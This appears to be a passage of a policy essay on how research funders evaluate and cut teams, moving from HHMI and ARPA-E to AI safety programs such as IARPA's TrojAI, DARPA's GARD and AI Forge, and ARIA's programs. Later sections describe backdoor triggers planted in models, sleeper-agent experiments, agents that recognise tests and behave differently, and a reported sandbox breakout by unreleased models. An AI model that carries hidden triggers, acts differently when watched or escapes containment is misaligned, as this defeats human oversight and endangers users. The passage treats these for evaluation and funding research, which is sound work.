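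The two groups' output was about the same for three years after the appointments, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. A program manager who compared the groups after a one-year or two-year phase would have found no benefit from the extra freedom. This fits the complaint of Tether's critics that yearly reviews discourage ambitious research, though these biologists did not take a common test.

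The Howard Hughes Medical Institute ended 15.5 percent of appointments after the first term and 28 percent of the remainder after the second. About four in ten investigators therefore lose their appointment within two terms, which is a serious threat. But the threat comes late, and investigators who lose their appointment get two more years of reduced support while they look for other money. They also submit only their five best papers at each review, so a string of failed experiments does not necessarily hurt them.

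The first review also seems to have been lenient about results. Azoulay and colleagues found that a scientist's achievements predicted renewal after the second term but not after the first. But Howard Hughes dropped only about eleven people at the first review, so a weak connection would have been hard to detect.

The biggest problem with the study is that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute did not choose its investigators at random. Their output was already rising just before their appointments, and the selection committee may have recognized people who were about to do something new. Azoulay and colleagues reply that a committee that only picked rising stars would not have picked people who then failed more often. This is a good argument against the simplest version of the objection, but they concede that a committee might be good at spotting ambitious risk-takers.

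The investigators also had more money. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the investigators published no more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH grants. The study also cannot separate the effect of tolerating early failure from the effects of the freedom to change projects or the detailed advice investigators received from reviewers. The blog Nintil calls the reported effect huge and "perhaps too good to be true", and doubts that a system built for a narrow elite would work for ordinary scientists. Azoulay and colleagues say it is unclear how easily, or at what cost, a funder could expand the system.

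Manso wrote the theory and helped write both studies that support it, so the three are less independent than work from separate sources would be. This makes the replication more valuable, but it is not a reason to reject the studies' results.

### Do managers cut the right projects?

Program managers at the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which follows DARPA's model within the US Department of Energy, can end a project at almost any time. By law, they must also recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017).

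The average ARPA-E award was $2.3 million. Each project has its own milestones, which the funded team and the program manager negotiate at the start. Every quarter the manager rates the project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed important milestones and may not recover. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney analyzed these records for the agency's first six years.

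Managers often changed milestones but rarely ended projects. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or removed, and the share with any change is probably higher because the database did not record every revision to a target or date. The National Academies report that 25 of 440 completed projects (about 6 percent) ended early, but elsewhere they count only 234 completed projects, which would make the rate 11 percent. On average, projects received $200,000 and half a year more than originally planned.

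About 39 percent of projects received at least one red rating, so even at the higher termination rate, most of them continued. Of the projects with a red rating, 66 percent were red again in the next quarter, 29 percent improved to yellow and 5 percent improved to green. If ARPA-E had automatically ended every project after two red ratings in a row, about a third of those projects would otherwise have improved by the following quarter, assuming a project's chance of recovery depended only on its latest rating.

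Poor ratings at ARPA-E predicted termination. All but three of the projects that ended early were rated red in their last quarter, and the most common reason for ending one was missed milestones. This is limited evidence, because the same manager usually gave the rating and recommended the termination, and a manager who had already lost faith in a project had reason to rate it red. ARPA-E had no equivalent of NIST to score the work independently.

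About 70 percent of projects changed managers at least once, and Goldstein and Kearney found no significant relationship between these changes and early termination. If managers had mostly been ending projects they personally disliked, one might expect new managers to end projects their predecessors had chosen. But with only 25 terminations, the analysis could have missed a moderate effect.

Goldstein and Kearney (2020) report in *Know when to fold ‘em* that managers responded more strongly to poor performance than to good performance. They also found that projects whose budget or schedule ARPA-E had cut were less likely to produce short-term research results than projects that ended up at a similar size without a cut.

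Goldstein and Kearney take this as evidence that active management can make public research more productive if the funder accepts high risks at the start. ARPA-E did. Almost half its projects would not have been funded if it had simply chosen the proposals with the best reviews, and among proposals with the same average score, managers preferred those on which reviewers disagreed. A funder can afford to start more high-risk projects if it can stop funding the ones that fail.

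But the cuts themselves may have caused some of the low output that seems to justify them. A team that learns halfway through a project that it will lose money may lose staff or spend the remaining time looking for new grants. To tell whether this happened, ARPA-E would have to choose at random which of its doubtful projects to cut. It would also need to know what the saved money achieved elsewhere.

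Goldstein has compared how ARPA-E's projects fared with how safer ones did. In Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, she said that the agency's opponents assume its risky bets will lose more public money, and that this is "not the case". But ARPA-E also chose different projects from other energy programs and helped the teams it funded plan for the market, so a good record would not show that the threat of termination had helped.

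A program manager also learns less from ARPA-E's milestones than from a common test. When a team misses its own milestone, the manager has to decide whether the team did poorly or the milestone was too ambitious. When BBN missed its Chinese translation targets in GALE, DARPA could look at the other teams' scores on the same material. But a manager cannot relax a common target for one team without being unfair to the others, so it is harder to correct when it turns out to be wrong.

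### Failures that teach something

Ending a project is more useful if the funder finds out why it failed. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* (Issues in Science and Technology), the anthropologist Adam Russell argues that agencies like DARPA neglect this. Russell managed programs at IARPA and DARPA and, in 2022, temporarily served as the first head of ARPA-H, a health research agency. When he tried to find out what made such agencies work, he found plenty of opinions but too little data to test them.

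Russell distinguishes a technical failure from a mistake. A team that tries a promising method and learns that it does not work has failed technically, but has not necessarily made a mistake. A funder whose programs never fail may be making the mistake of choosing only safe ones. According to Russell, the unofficial consensus is that 5 to 30 percent of an agency's programs should succeed.

He wants program managers to write down, before a program starts, how likely they think it is to succeed, and to examine afterward what went right and wrong. An agency could then check its managers' forecasts as IARPA checked forecasts of world events. Suppose a manager gives each of 20 programs a 20 percent chance. If four succeed, the forecasts look sensible, but if 16 do, the programs were much safer than the manager claimed.

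Judging individual managers this way would take a long time. If a manager runs ten programs that each have a 10 percent chance of success, all ten will fail about 35 percent of the time, so an overseer who punished that manager would often be punishing bad luck. Most managers also leave after a few years, having run far fewer than ten programs. The records would be more useful for judging a whole agency.

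Russell thinks funders should be willing to end programs. He praises the questions that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director in the 1970s, required managers to answer about a proposed program, such as what it was trying to do and who would care. Russell thinks clear principles like these help an agency end programs that most government offices would continue. But he complains that some managers use the questions to justify decisions they have already made by instinct. People whose programs end should be able to understand why.

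Russell acknowledges that agencies have a motive to avoid keeping such records. A list of failures gives critics in Congress something to quote, and an agency can't be blamed for results it never measured. The National Academies' panel on ARPA-E made a recommendation similar to his. It asked the agency to compile lessons from all its projects, including those it had terminated, according to Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks*.

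Common tests help show whether a failure is particular to one team. If every team does badly on Mandarin, the problem is probably the language or the target, but if only one team does, the problem is probably the team. Scores alone do not show the cause, however, as with the unexplained differences between Babel's languages. Russell bases his argument on his experience and expects some of his own predictions to be wrong. No study has compared agencies that keep such records with agencies that do not.

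### When is cutting a team likely to help?

Cutting teams is easiest to defend when the funder knows what it wants and familiar methods can probably deliver it. Even in Manso's theory, short contracts and strict termination rules suit that kind of work. If a funder needs a speech recognizer with a lower error rate by next year, it wants steady improvement and loses little if the threat of being cut discourages teams from exploring.

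The measure also has to be reliable enough to distinguish between the teams, or the funder may drop the better of two teams with close scores. Without such a measure, ARPA-E's practice of using milestones as a reason to talk to the team is probably better than a fixed rule.

Dropping the wrong team does less harm when a funder has several viable approaches, but only if the remaining teams work differently. Suppose three teams use independent methods that each have a 30 percent chance of solving a problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. Dropping a team at random reduces it to 51 percent. If the funder has only one team, dropping it reduces the chance from 30 percent to zero. If all three teams use the same method and will succeed or fail together, dropping one barely changes the chance of success, but the extra teams added little anyway. Before dropping a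 team, a funder should therefore consider how its method differs from the others, as well as its score.

Finally, the results have to arrive before the funder decides whether to continue funding. IARPA's forecasting tournament met this condition because one team was clearly ahead within two years. The Howard Hughes investigators needed four or five years to pull ahead of their peers, so a funder who wanted similar work would have to wait at least that long or accept that its early decisions were guesses.

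These conditions are hardest to meet in the kind of research that agencies like DARPA say they exist to fund. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues conclude that the ARPA model suits research with a practical mission on early-stage technologies, when progress is still slow but may soon speed up. At that stage, scores are the least reliable guide to how good a method will become. A funder can partly avoid the problem by setting aside money for unconventional methods, as DARPA did in EARS.

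## How do public funders of AI safety research test what they pay for?

Of six public programs for AI safety research in the United States and Britain, two tested their teams on common tasks, and a third planned an arena for this. The other three pay for separate projects. IARPA's TrojAI most resembled DARPA's language programs, because NIST tested its teams on hidden data in many rounds and set a numerical target. But IARPA told the teams to cooperate, and there is no sign that it dropped any for a low score.

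### A search for hidden triggers

A Trojan, or backdoor, is behavior that someone has hidden in an AI model and can set off with a trigger. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), which invited researchers to apply for funding, gives the example of a model that reads traffic signs for a self-driving car. An attacker adds a few pictures to the training data that show stop signs with yellow squares on them, labeled as speed limit signs. The trained model still reads ordinary stop signs correctly, so its owner notices nothing, but the attacker can make a car run a stop sign by putting a yellow sticky note on it.

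TrojAI's teams had to write software that inspected a finished model and estimated the probability that it contained a Trojan. The software could examine the model's structure and internal numbers, called weights, but not its training data. Someone who gets a model from a vendor or a public website usually cannot examine the training data either.

Each item in TrojAI's test set was an entire AI model that the test team had to train, whereas in speech recognition each item was a recorded sentence. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, count 19,264 such models over the program, about half of them with Trojans.

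IARPA's web page *TrojAI* lists four lead contractors (Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International) and four testing partners, including NIST. The original plan was a base year and one option year. The teams started in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended the program and added the task of removing Trojans as well as finding them. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists a trial round and 27 others, the last from December 2024. The early rounds used models that classify images. Later ones used models that process text, play simple games, detect malicious software or, from April 2024, generate language.

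The funding announcement stated that the chosen teams were "not competing against each other". They would hold weekly meetings, share a chat system and regularly publish their code. A group could even win money for a tool that helped the others detect Trojans but did not detect them itself. The Army Research Office expected every team to stay for both years. DARPA's speech contractors also shared their methods at workshops, but the three teams in its GALE program knew that DARPA might drop the weakest.

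### The measure and the target

NIST first scored the detectors by cross-entropy. For each model, the score is:

cross-entropy = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the detector's probability that the model has a Trojan, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. NIST averaged this score over all the models in the test, and lower scores were better. A detector that always assigned a probability of 50 percent would score ln 2, or about 0.693.

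According to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), the target for the first round was a score below 0.3465, half the score for guessing. A detector could just meet it by giving the correct answer a probability of 71 percent for every model.

Like the Brier score in IARPA's forecasting tournament, cross-entropy rewards honest probabilities, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Suppose two detectors are right about the same 95 models out of 100. The first always gives its answer a probability of 90 percent and scores 0.95 × 0.105 + 0.05 × 2.303, or about 0.22. The second gives the same yes-or-no answers but always with a probability of 99.99 percent, so it scores about 0.46 and misses the target.

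According to Reese and colleagues, teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and soon learned to avoid extreme ones. That time went into improving the score rather than finding Trojans. The program later changed its main measure to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen altered model a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The two detectors in the example would get the same ROC-AUC.

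Unlike Babel's official score, the new measure does not require teams to choose a cutoff in advance. It shows how well a detector ranks models, but it does not provide the cutoff that somebody who has bought one model needs to reach a decision about it.

### A second hidden test set

For the first round, NIST gave the teams 1,000 labeled models to learn from and kept 100 others for the test. Teams could submit a new detector roughly every 12 hours. A team that kept making small changes and watching its score could slowly adapt its detector to the test models without seeing them. NIST kept another 100 models, the holdout set, to check for this.

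In August 2020 NIST ran five detectors that had met the target on the test set against the holdout set.

| Team | Cross-entropy on holdout set | 95% margin | Below 0.3465? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IceTorch | 0.225 | ±0.098 | Yes |
| IceTorch (second entry) | 0.233 | ±0.083 | Yes |
| Perspecta | 0.281 | ±0.117 | Yes |
| trojaicy | 0.399 | ±0.123 | No |
| Cassandra-XF | 0.414 | ±0.127 | No |

NIST concluded that the teams, as a group, had not adapted their detectors too closely to the test set. That is fair, but two of the four teams missed a target they had just met. Some of this was probably luck. NIST had picked these detectors because they did well on one sample of 100 models, so some were likely to do worse on another. A sample of 100 models is also too small to decide close results. Only IceTorch's two entries were clearly better than the target. Perspecta passed and trojaicy failed, but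 either result could have gone the other way on another sample. If IARPA had used the target to decide which teams to keep funding, it would have needed a much larger test.

Reese and colleagues later compared scores on the training, test and holdout sets for the fourth round, in February 2021. Detectors often scored higher on the training models than on the hidden ones, but not noticeably higher on the test set than on the holdout set. The teams were therefore fitting their detectors too closely to the models NIST had given them, rather than extracting information about the hidden ones.

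### Running the teams' software

Teams in GALE ran the test on their own computers, on the honor system. Teams in TrojAI sent their software to NIST, which ran it on its own machines with the network disconnected, so no researcher could look at the hidden models or intervene while the software ran. This was more work for the teams, because research software often needs its author to fix it when it fails.

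It also gave NIST working copies of the detectors. When the third round opened, NIST took the detectors that teams were still sharing and automatically ran them on the new test set, as Kulp-McDowall announced to participants. The test team could also run new detectors on old models. NIST's chart of speech recognition could not show overall progress because the task kept changing, but a funder that keeps the software can test systems from several years on the same material.

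The test team did this for three rounds of image models, from August 2020 to February 2021. One team, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, improved in the way IARPA had hoped. Its detectors for the earliest of these rounds did poorly on the latest models, while some of its detectors for the latest round also did well on the earliest models and reasonably well on those in between. Other teams' detectors did well only on models from the round they were built for. For example, ARM-UCSD did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on the other two sets. A team could therefore meet each new target by rebuilding its detector, without getting much closer to one that a buyer could use on an unfamiliar model.

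NIST warns in *Results*, its guide to the public leaderboard, that the scores "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

### What the detectors could and could not find

Most of the successful detectors used one of two methods. In weight analysis, a team calculates features of the weights, such as their averages and norms, for many models known to be clean or altered, then trains a second program to tell the two groups apart. In trigger inversion, software searches for a change to the input that makes the model switch to a wrong answer. If such a change is easy to find, that suggests somebody planted it. Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably more successful, especially on larger models, but it needs much more computing.

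Weight analysis works best with many labeled examples, and a buyer with one suspicious model is unlikely to have 1,000 similar ones. The program therefore reduced the number of training models over time, much as IARPA's Babel program had planned to give its teams less transcribed speech. The first language-model round, in April 2024, had only 12 training models. Storage costs may have been another reason, since all 24 models in that round needed more than twice the storage of the 1,200 in the first image round.

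The hidden test for that round also had only 12 models. The best detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1.0, but an imperfect detector could do that by chance on such a small test. If half the models had Trojans and the detectors' outputs followed bell curves, a detector with a long-run score of 0.9 would score 1.0 about one time in five.

The test team then tried those four detectors on altered models it had left out of the official test because they responded to their triggers 95 percent of the time or less. That lower reliability might not matter to an attacker who can try a trigger many times. On these models the detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst did no better than guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions, the same kind of change had lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. The perfect scores in 2024 therefore depended partly on which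 models the test team included, just as Harpy's score in 1976 depended on the narrow grammar its builders chose.

Even the labels in the answer key were not entirely clear. Some clean models had what Reese and colleagues call natural Trojans, which are mistaken shortcuts learned from ordinary training data. For example, a model might learn to recognize cows by the grass around them, which an attacker could exploit. A detector that flagged such a model lost points for a false alarm, although it had found a real weakness that a buyer might find useful to know about.

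The test team also combined detectors and found that combinations from several teams did better than combinations from one team. This is a practical reason to keep teams with different methods, since a team with a mediocre score may still catch Trojans that the top-scoring team misses.

### Removing a Trojan without ruining the model

In 2024, NIST began to test whether teams could repair altered models. Its measure, called fidelity, multiplies the share of the attack that the repair removed by the share of the model's accuracy that survived:

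fidelity = (attack rate before − attack rate after) / attack rate before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

The attack rate is how often the trigger works. If a repair reduces it from 90 to 30 percent, while the model's accuracy falls from 80 to 72 percent, fidelity is 0.67 × 0.9, or 0.6. For clean models, which have no attack to remove, NIST counted the first factor as 1, so their fidelity depended only on the loss of accuracy.

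Reese and colleagues reproduce the leaderboard for a language-model round, with entries up to December 2024. The entry with the highest fidelity scored 0.52, and triggers still worked 66 percent of the time after its repair. Another entry reduced that rate to about 40 percent, but its repaired models answered only 25 percent of the questions correctly on a standard multiple-choice exam, which is no better than guessing among the four answers offered.

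The winning score of 0.52 looks weaker still next to a baseline. The averages on the leaderboard imply that 9 of the 21 models were clean. A program that returned every model unchanged would get full marks for those 9 and nothing for the other 12, for a fidelity of about 0.43. An entry under the name of NIST's own sample code came third out of seven, with 0.45. Without a baseline, an overseer might think that a score of 0.52 meant the problem was half solved.

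### What followed from a low score

IARPA does not seem to have used the tests to drop teams, although the Army Research Office could have declined a team's option year. All four lead contractors contributed to the final report. A subteam entered as TrinitySRITrojAI-SBU made many attempts at the February 2021 round but never came close to the target. It was still entering tests in late 2024, and the final report lists a researcher from Stony Brook University, presumably the SBU in its name, in SRI's team.

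Keeping every team in the program had an advantage that the economist Gustavo Manso's theory would predict. Once a team had met a round's target, it often began to submit more experimental detectors, many of which scored worse. A team that feared for its funding might have hidden such failures or never tried the ideas. But the program has no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether threatening to cut teams' funding would have produced better detectors.

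Reese and colleagues judge that TrojAI achieved its core objectives, and credit it with widely used test data and working detectors. They also write that removing Trojans completely is still unsolved, and that large language models make the traditional detection methods obsolete. The program's largest models had about 9 billion parameters, and it did not test AI agents or models built for advanced reasoning. Reese and colleagues ran the program, tested it or were paid to work on it, so the limits they admit are more persuasive than their praise. Reese, the program manager, told AFCEA, a defense technology association, that TrojAI had a "massive scientific impact" and led to more than 150 publications. The publications are evidence of activity, but a program of separate grants might have produced as many.

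The tests also attracted less outside engagement than IARPA had wanted, according to Reese and colleagues. Anyone could enter the leaderboard or download the released models, and researchers around the world did use the data.

### Testing against an opponent

DARPA's GARD program (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), announced in 2019, dealt with deceptive inputs, which are pictures or sounds that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misreads them, without tampering with the model itself. A separate group of evaluators used Armory, an open-source system for repeating such tests, to test the teams' defenses against attacks.

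An attacker who knows how a defense works can design an attack to get around it. If a defense scores high, it may be good, or the evaluators' attacks may have been weak, and an attack that was hard to stop one year may be easy to stop the next. Speech recognition never had this complication, because a recording does not change when the recognizer improves.

TrojAI mostly avoided testing detectors against attackers who adapt to them. Its funding announcement excluded research on new attacks designed to escape detection, although the test team could use any that other researchers published. Scores were easier to compare because no one was redesigning the Trojans in response to the latest detectors, but they were a worse guide to how detectors would perform against an attacker who adapted. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that many early rounds used simple attacks and that the program explored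 advanced ones only to a limited extent.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder modeled on DARPA, wants to test the work it funds against active opponents. Its program on AI agents that make deals and payments for people has nearly £50 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*. The program centers on the Arena, a physical site where agents will run small businesses that trade with one another and sell real products. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) describes the Arena as a live, adversarial environment for testing the tools and research that ARIA funds. Anyone in the world will be able to compete for a share of a prize pool of several million pounds.

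Like DARPA's open tests, the Arena includes both funded teams and volunteers, but ARIA pays for the research separately. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for 3 to 18 months, with possible renewal. A team that does badly in the Arena will miss a prize, and ARIA could also consider the result when deciding whether to renew the team's grant.

ARIA chose its first teams before its test, the Arena, existed. The deadline for research proposals was March 24, 2026, and the request for a partner to help design and build the Arena is dated the next day. ARIA planned to open it in the third quarter of 2026. Charles Wayne, by contrast, made evaluation methods an important part of the first phase of DARPA's machine translation program. Choosing teams first lets ARIA adapt the test to what they produce, but it meant applicants could not know exactly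 how their work would be measured.

### Separate projects

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project supports research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. The institute says the project's first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each. According to the official listing, *The Alignment Project*, grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers are also offered computing power.

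These projects do not share a task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* invites work on two broad questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions they may attempt, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Applicants come from fields as different as computer science and cognitive science. A mathematician's proof and a psychologist's experiment might both help, but no test could rank them, so the institute has to rely on expert judgment. This lets it cover many more ideas than TrojAI did, but makes weak projects harder to recognize.

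Companies that build AI systems pay for part of this research. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, and Anthropic is also a funder. These companies have a commercial interest in what the research finds, so an independent evaluator would be useful for a reason that did not arise in DARPA's speech program.

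The US National Science Foundation (NSF) also pays for separate projects. In 2023 the NSF and the charity Open Philanthropy started Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million program of university grants. As with most NSF grants, other scientists review the proposals, and a researcher whose idea fails may find the next grant harder to win.

### When the plan becomes outdated

ARIA's Safeguarded AI program develops mathematical tools for checking that AI systems are safe to use. ARIA had also planned to pay for specialized AI systems that would use these tools. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) asked for proposals by October 1, 2025, for work on these systems from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027. On November 28, ARIA announced that it would not invest in them.

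ARIA changed its plan for the Safeguarded AI program, though no team had failed a test. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that commercial AI had improved faster than the agency expected, so it would do more good by expanding the tools themselves. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* reports that the change moved £18 million and gives a second reason for it, that countries had become less likely to agree soon on a common procedure for checking AI systems before use. The program now concentrates on the tools and on applying them to cybersecurity.

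A yearly test of the funded teams might not have revealed this problem, because they could all have improved while commercial systems overtook them. The test would have needed outside entrants, like AT&T in DARPA's speech tests. ARIA instead used evidence from outside the program. Its revised thesis links to METR's estimates of how long a task AI systems can complete and to Epoch AI's index of their capabilities, both of which track commercial models.

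The table compares the six programs.

| Program | Size or length | Form of award | Common task? | Who judges the work | What can follow from a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI (IARPA) | Two years planned, later extended | Contracts or grants | Yes | NIST and other test partners | Loss of the option year, though IARPA expected to keep all teams |
| GARD (DARPA) | Several years | Mainly contracts | Yes, with attackers | A separate evaluation group | DARPA can end a team's work between phases |
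| Scaling Trust (ARIA) | Nearly £50 million | Grants and prizes | Planned, in the Arena | ARIA and its Arena partner | No prize, and perhaps no renewal |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | £18 million redirected by 2026 | Separate awards for each part | No | ARIA's program staff | ARIA can move money to other work |
| Alignment Project (UK AI Security Institute) | Over £27 million in first round | Grants, typically £50,000 to £1 million | No | The institute and expert advisers | No common score to compare with other projects |
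| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF) | $20 million | Grants | No | Other scientists | A harder case for the next grant |

### Testing companies' models

Governments also test commercial AI models. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with AI companies that let it examine their models. These tests can show what a model can do or whether its safeguards hold. The companies aren't performers in a research program, though, and a funder can't tell from a bad result which of several research teams has the better idea for fixing the problem.

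The two activities can share people and data. In July 2026 NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation, which adds to the evaluators and test material available in government, so a funder that wanted another program like TrojAI might have less to build from scratch. But neither this evaluation nor the center's agreements determines which researchers receive public money. A funding agency would still have to choose a task, pay teams to attempt it and say in advance how it would use their scores.

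## Which parts of the method can AI safety funders use?

Public funders of AI safety research can use hidden tests and independent evaluators when the evaluator knows the right answer, for example because it planted the fault that the teams have to find. They have much less reason to copy down-selection, because few safety programs in 2026 have enough teams on one task, or a large enough test, for the funder to tell which team to drop.

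### What each use requires

A funder could hold even a single team accountable, because this requires only an agreed target and an outside test on material the team has not seen. For example, the funder could pay a laboratory to build a tool for finding backdoors in AI models, and have NIST test it on 100 models withheld from the laboratory.

Down-selection also requires several teams working on the same task and a test large enough to show which teams perform better. The teams must need the money too, because losing a grant matters little to a laboratory that can easily replace it.

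To justify a program to its overseers, a manager needs an independent evaluator and scores that stay comparable over several years, but not competing teams. Overseers may read too much into a good score. Users of a poor speech recognizer noticed its mistakes, but a safeguard that fails once in 10,000 uses has about a 90 percent chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

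### Is there a right answer to score against?

AI Forge is a new research program that DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its guide for university teams, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), lists 15 challenges in understanding AI models, controlling them and protecting them from attack. An evaluator could score some of these fairly easily, for example by checking whether an AI agent gets out of a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). But for another challenge, judging scientific work done by AI systems that know more than human experts, DARPA expects tasks without "clear or immediate ground truth".

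*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (David Africa, 2026) argues that the main bottleneck in alignment research is turning vague concerns into precise questions, since AI is rapidly automating the technical work that follows. If that is right, a funder that pays only for measurable results will not fund the earlier work of making those questions precise enough to test.

### Can an evaluator get the models and keep the test hidden?

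Companies hold the strongest models, and a tool that examines a model's weights can't be used if those weights are secret. According to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, evaluators with no relationship to AI companies often cannot get full access. They can build tests from models with published weights, but these models lag the best ones by about eight months, according to an estimate in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

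The best models also change during a program. A team that starts a two-year phase with the latest model will finish with an outdated one. DARPA plans to revise AI Forge's challenges every six months, which keeps them relevant but makes scores harder to compare. A program could keep some old models in every test to measure progress and add new ones to check whether the teams' methods still work.

The US government has begun to get early access to some models. A June 2026 executive order asks participating developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before selected partners receive them. That might be long enough to run finished tools on a model, but the order is meant to assess the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, not to test researchers' ideas.

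The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the order's standard and decides which models meet it. The federation, a policy research group, wants federally funded research centers to check the assessments, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work and they do not depend on AI companies for money. Two of its candidates, MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, have experience from IARPA's Babel tests. The federation's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new center of this kind at the Commerce Department.

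Fist and colleagues would instead expand CAISI, giving it at least $84 million a year and placing some staff inside AI companies. This would give evaluators a much better view of the strongest models. It could also make them reluctant to publish results that embarrass the companies whose cooperation they need.

Hiding the test from the teams may no longer be enough, because a capable AI agent can work out that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose a team builds a safeguard to stop an agent from stealing data. If the agent recognizes the test and doesn't try to steal anything, the safeguard will get a perfect score even though it blocked nothing. DARPA wants evaluators to disturb the agent's surroundings and see how it reacts, rather than watch it do a fixed set of tasks.

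The evaluator must also be able to contain the agent. The Institute for Progress says that in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal sandbox and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face. A university hosting a test of such models would need far better security than NIST needed for speech recordings.

### Are there enough teams, and would they miss the money?

The Institute for Progress describes a young field that develops ways to verify how AI companies and countries use their computing power. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on it. If they were divided into five teams of ten, a funder that cut two teams could push 40 percent of the field into other work.

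Public funding for AI safety research is also small compared with what AI companies spend. *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs*, an Institute for Progress essay by Krier and Wang, puts the cost of training a leading model in the billions of dollars. AI Forge plans projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more that last up to a year, according to its program manager (Marge 2026, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*). In DARPA's GALE program, each team's first award was $9.5 million to $13.9 million. A single rack of advanced AI hardware can now cost more than $3 million, so an AI Forge team could spend its whole award on one.

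Losing such an award would hardly affect an AI company but would matter to a university group, although the group might find private money. For example, *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences* describes funding of $300,000 to $1 million for one to three years, with computing power also available.

Offering access to AI models and computing may give a public funder more power than offering money. AI Forge promises universities access to both from leading companies, which few other funders can provide. But a team that lost this access might be unable to continue, so withdrawing it by mistake would do more damage than mistakenly cutting a grant.

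### Work whose value appears later

*Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), a position paper presented at a leading machine learning conference, questions whether scores should guide this research. It argues that judging research mainly by benchmarks (standard tests with published scores) penalizes ideas that become useful only later or for another purpose. The paper borrows the term "exaptation" from biology, where it means a trait that evolved for one function and later serves another. For example, bones that once worked the jaw became part of the mammalian ear.

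Ideas can be reused like this only if someone preserves them in the meantime. Lotfi and colleagues trace backpropagation, the method that trains today's neural networks, partly to a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors. They also describe the LSTM, a type of neural network published in 1997. For about a decade, researchers mostly preferred a rival method that scored better on the tests of the time. A program manager comparing scores in 2003 would have had little reason to fund the LSTM, which later powered voice assistants.

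The paper separately argues that whether an AI system is safe or aligned with human values depends on standards that people have to agree on, unlike whether a photograph shows a bird. Even precise standards can conflict. Several reasonable mathematical definitions of fairness, for example, are generally incompatible. Researchers also learned over decades that better speech recognition scores usually meant better recognizers. They have no such experience with alignment scores, and could spend years improving a number that has little to do with alignment.

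The historical examples are weaker evidence than they look, because they all eventually succeeded. Lotfi and colleagues admit that nobody can observe the ideas that died. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will prove essential. This is a reason to fund some variety of ideas, but a funder can't use it to decide how much variety to pay for.

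They also write that if they are wrong, the only harm would be "some inefficiency". This seems too optimistic for a public funder with a small budget, since money spent on an idea that never works could have improved a tool people need now. But their proposals are moderate. They want to keep benchmarks, judge exploratory work by other standards such as rigor and novelty, fund it for a limited time, and check afterward what came of it.

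### Planting the problem

Only part of safety research lacks agreed answers. People may never agree on what makes an AI model trustworthy, but an evaluator who has trained a model to misbehave on a certain date knows the fault is there. Researchers could use planted faults to compare methods before they agree on what alignment is, much as researchers with rival views of intelligence could compare theirs on DARPA's speech tests.

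The Institute for Progress' *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* describes a 2024 experiment that shows how such a test item could work. Researchers trained a model to hide security weaknesses in the code it wrote, but only when it received a trigger, such as a statement that the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. An evaluator could give such a model to several teams and score whether they found the trigger, without having to define a perfectly safe model.

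The method can test for hidden aims as well as backdoors. Suppose an evaluator trains 40 models and secretly teaches 20 of them to favor one company's products. Each team gets two days with each model to determine whether it has a hidden aim and, if so, what it is. The evaluator can then count the aims each team found, the ones it missed and the models it wrongly flagged.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* recommends experiments in which one team tampers with a model's training data and another tries to detect it. Its author expects most of the value today to come from improving detection techniques, with smaller benefits for forecasting the danger and deciding which security measures matter most. A funder can get all of these benefits without dropping the losing team.

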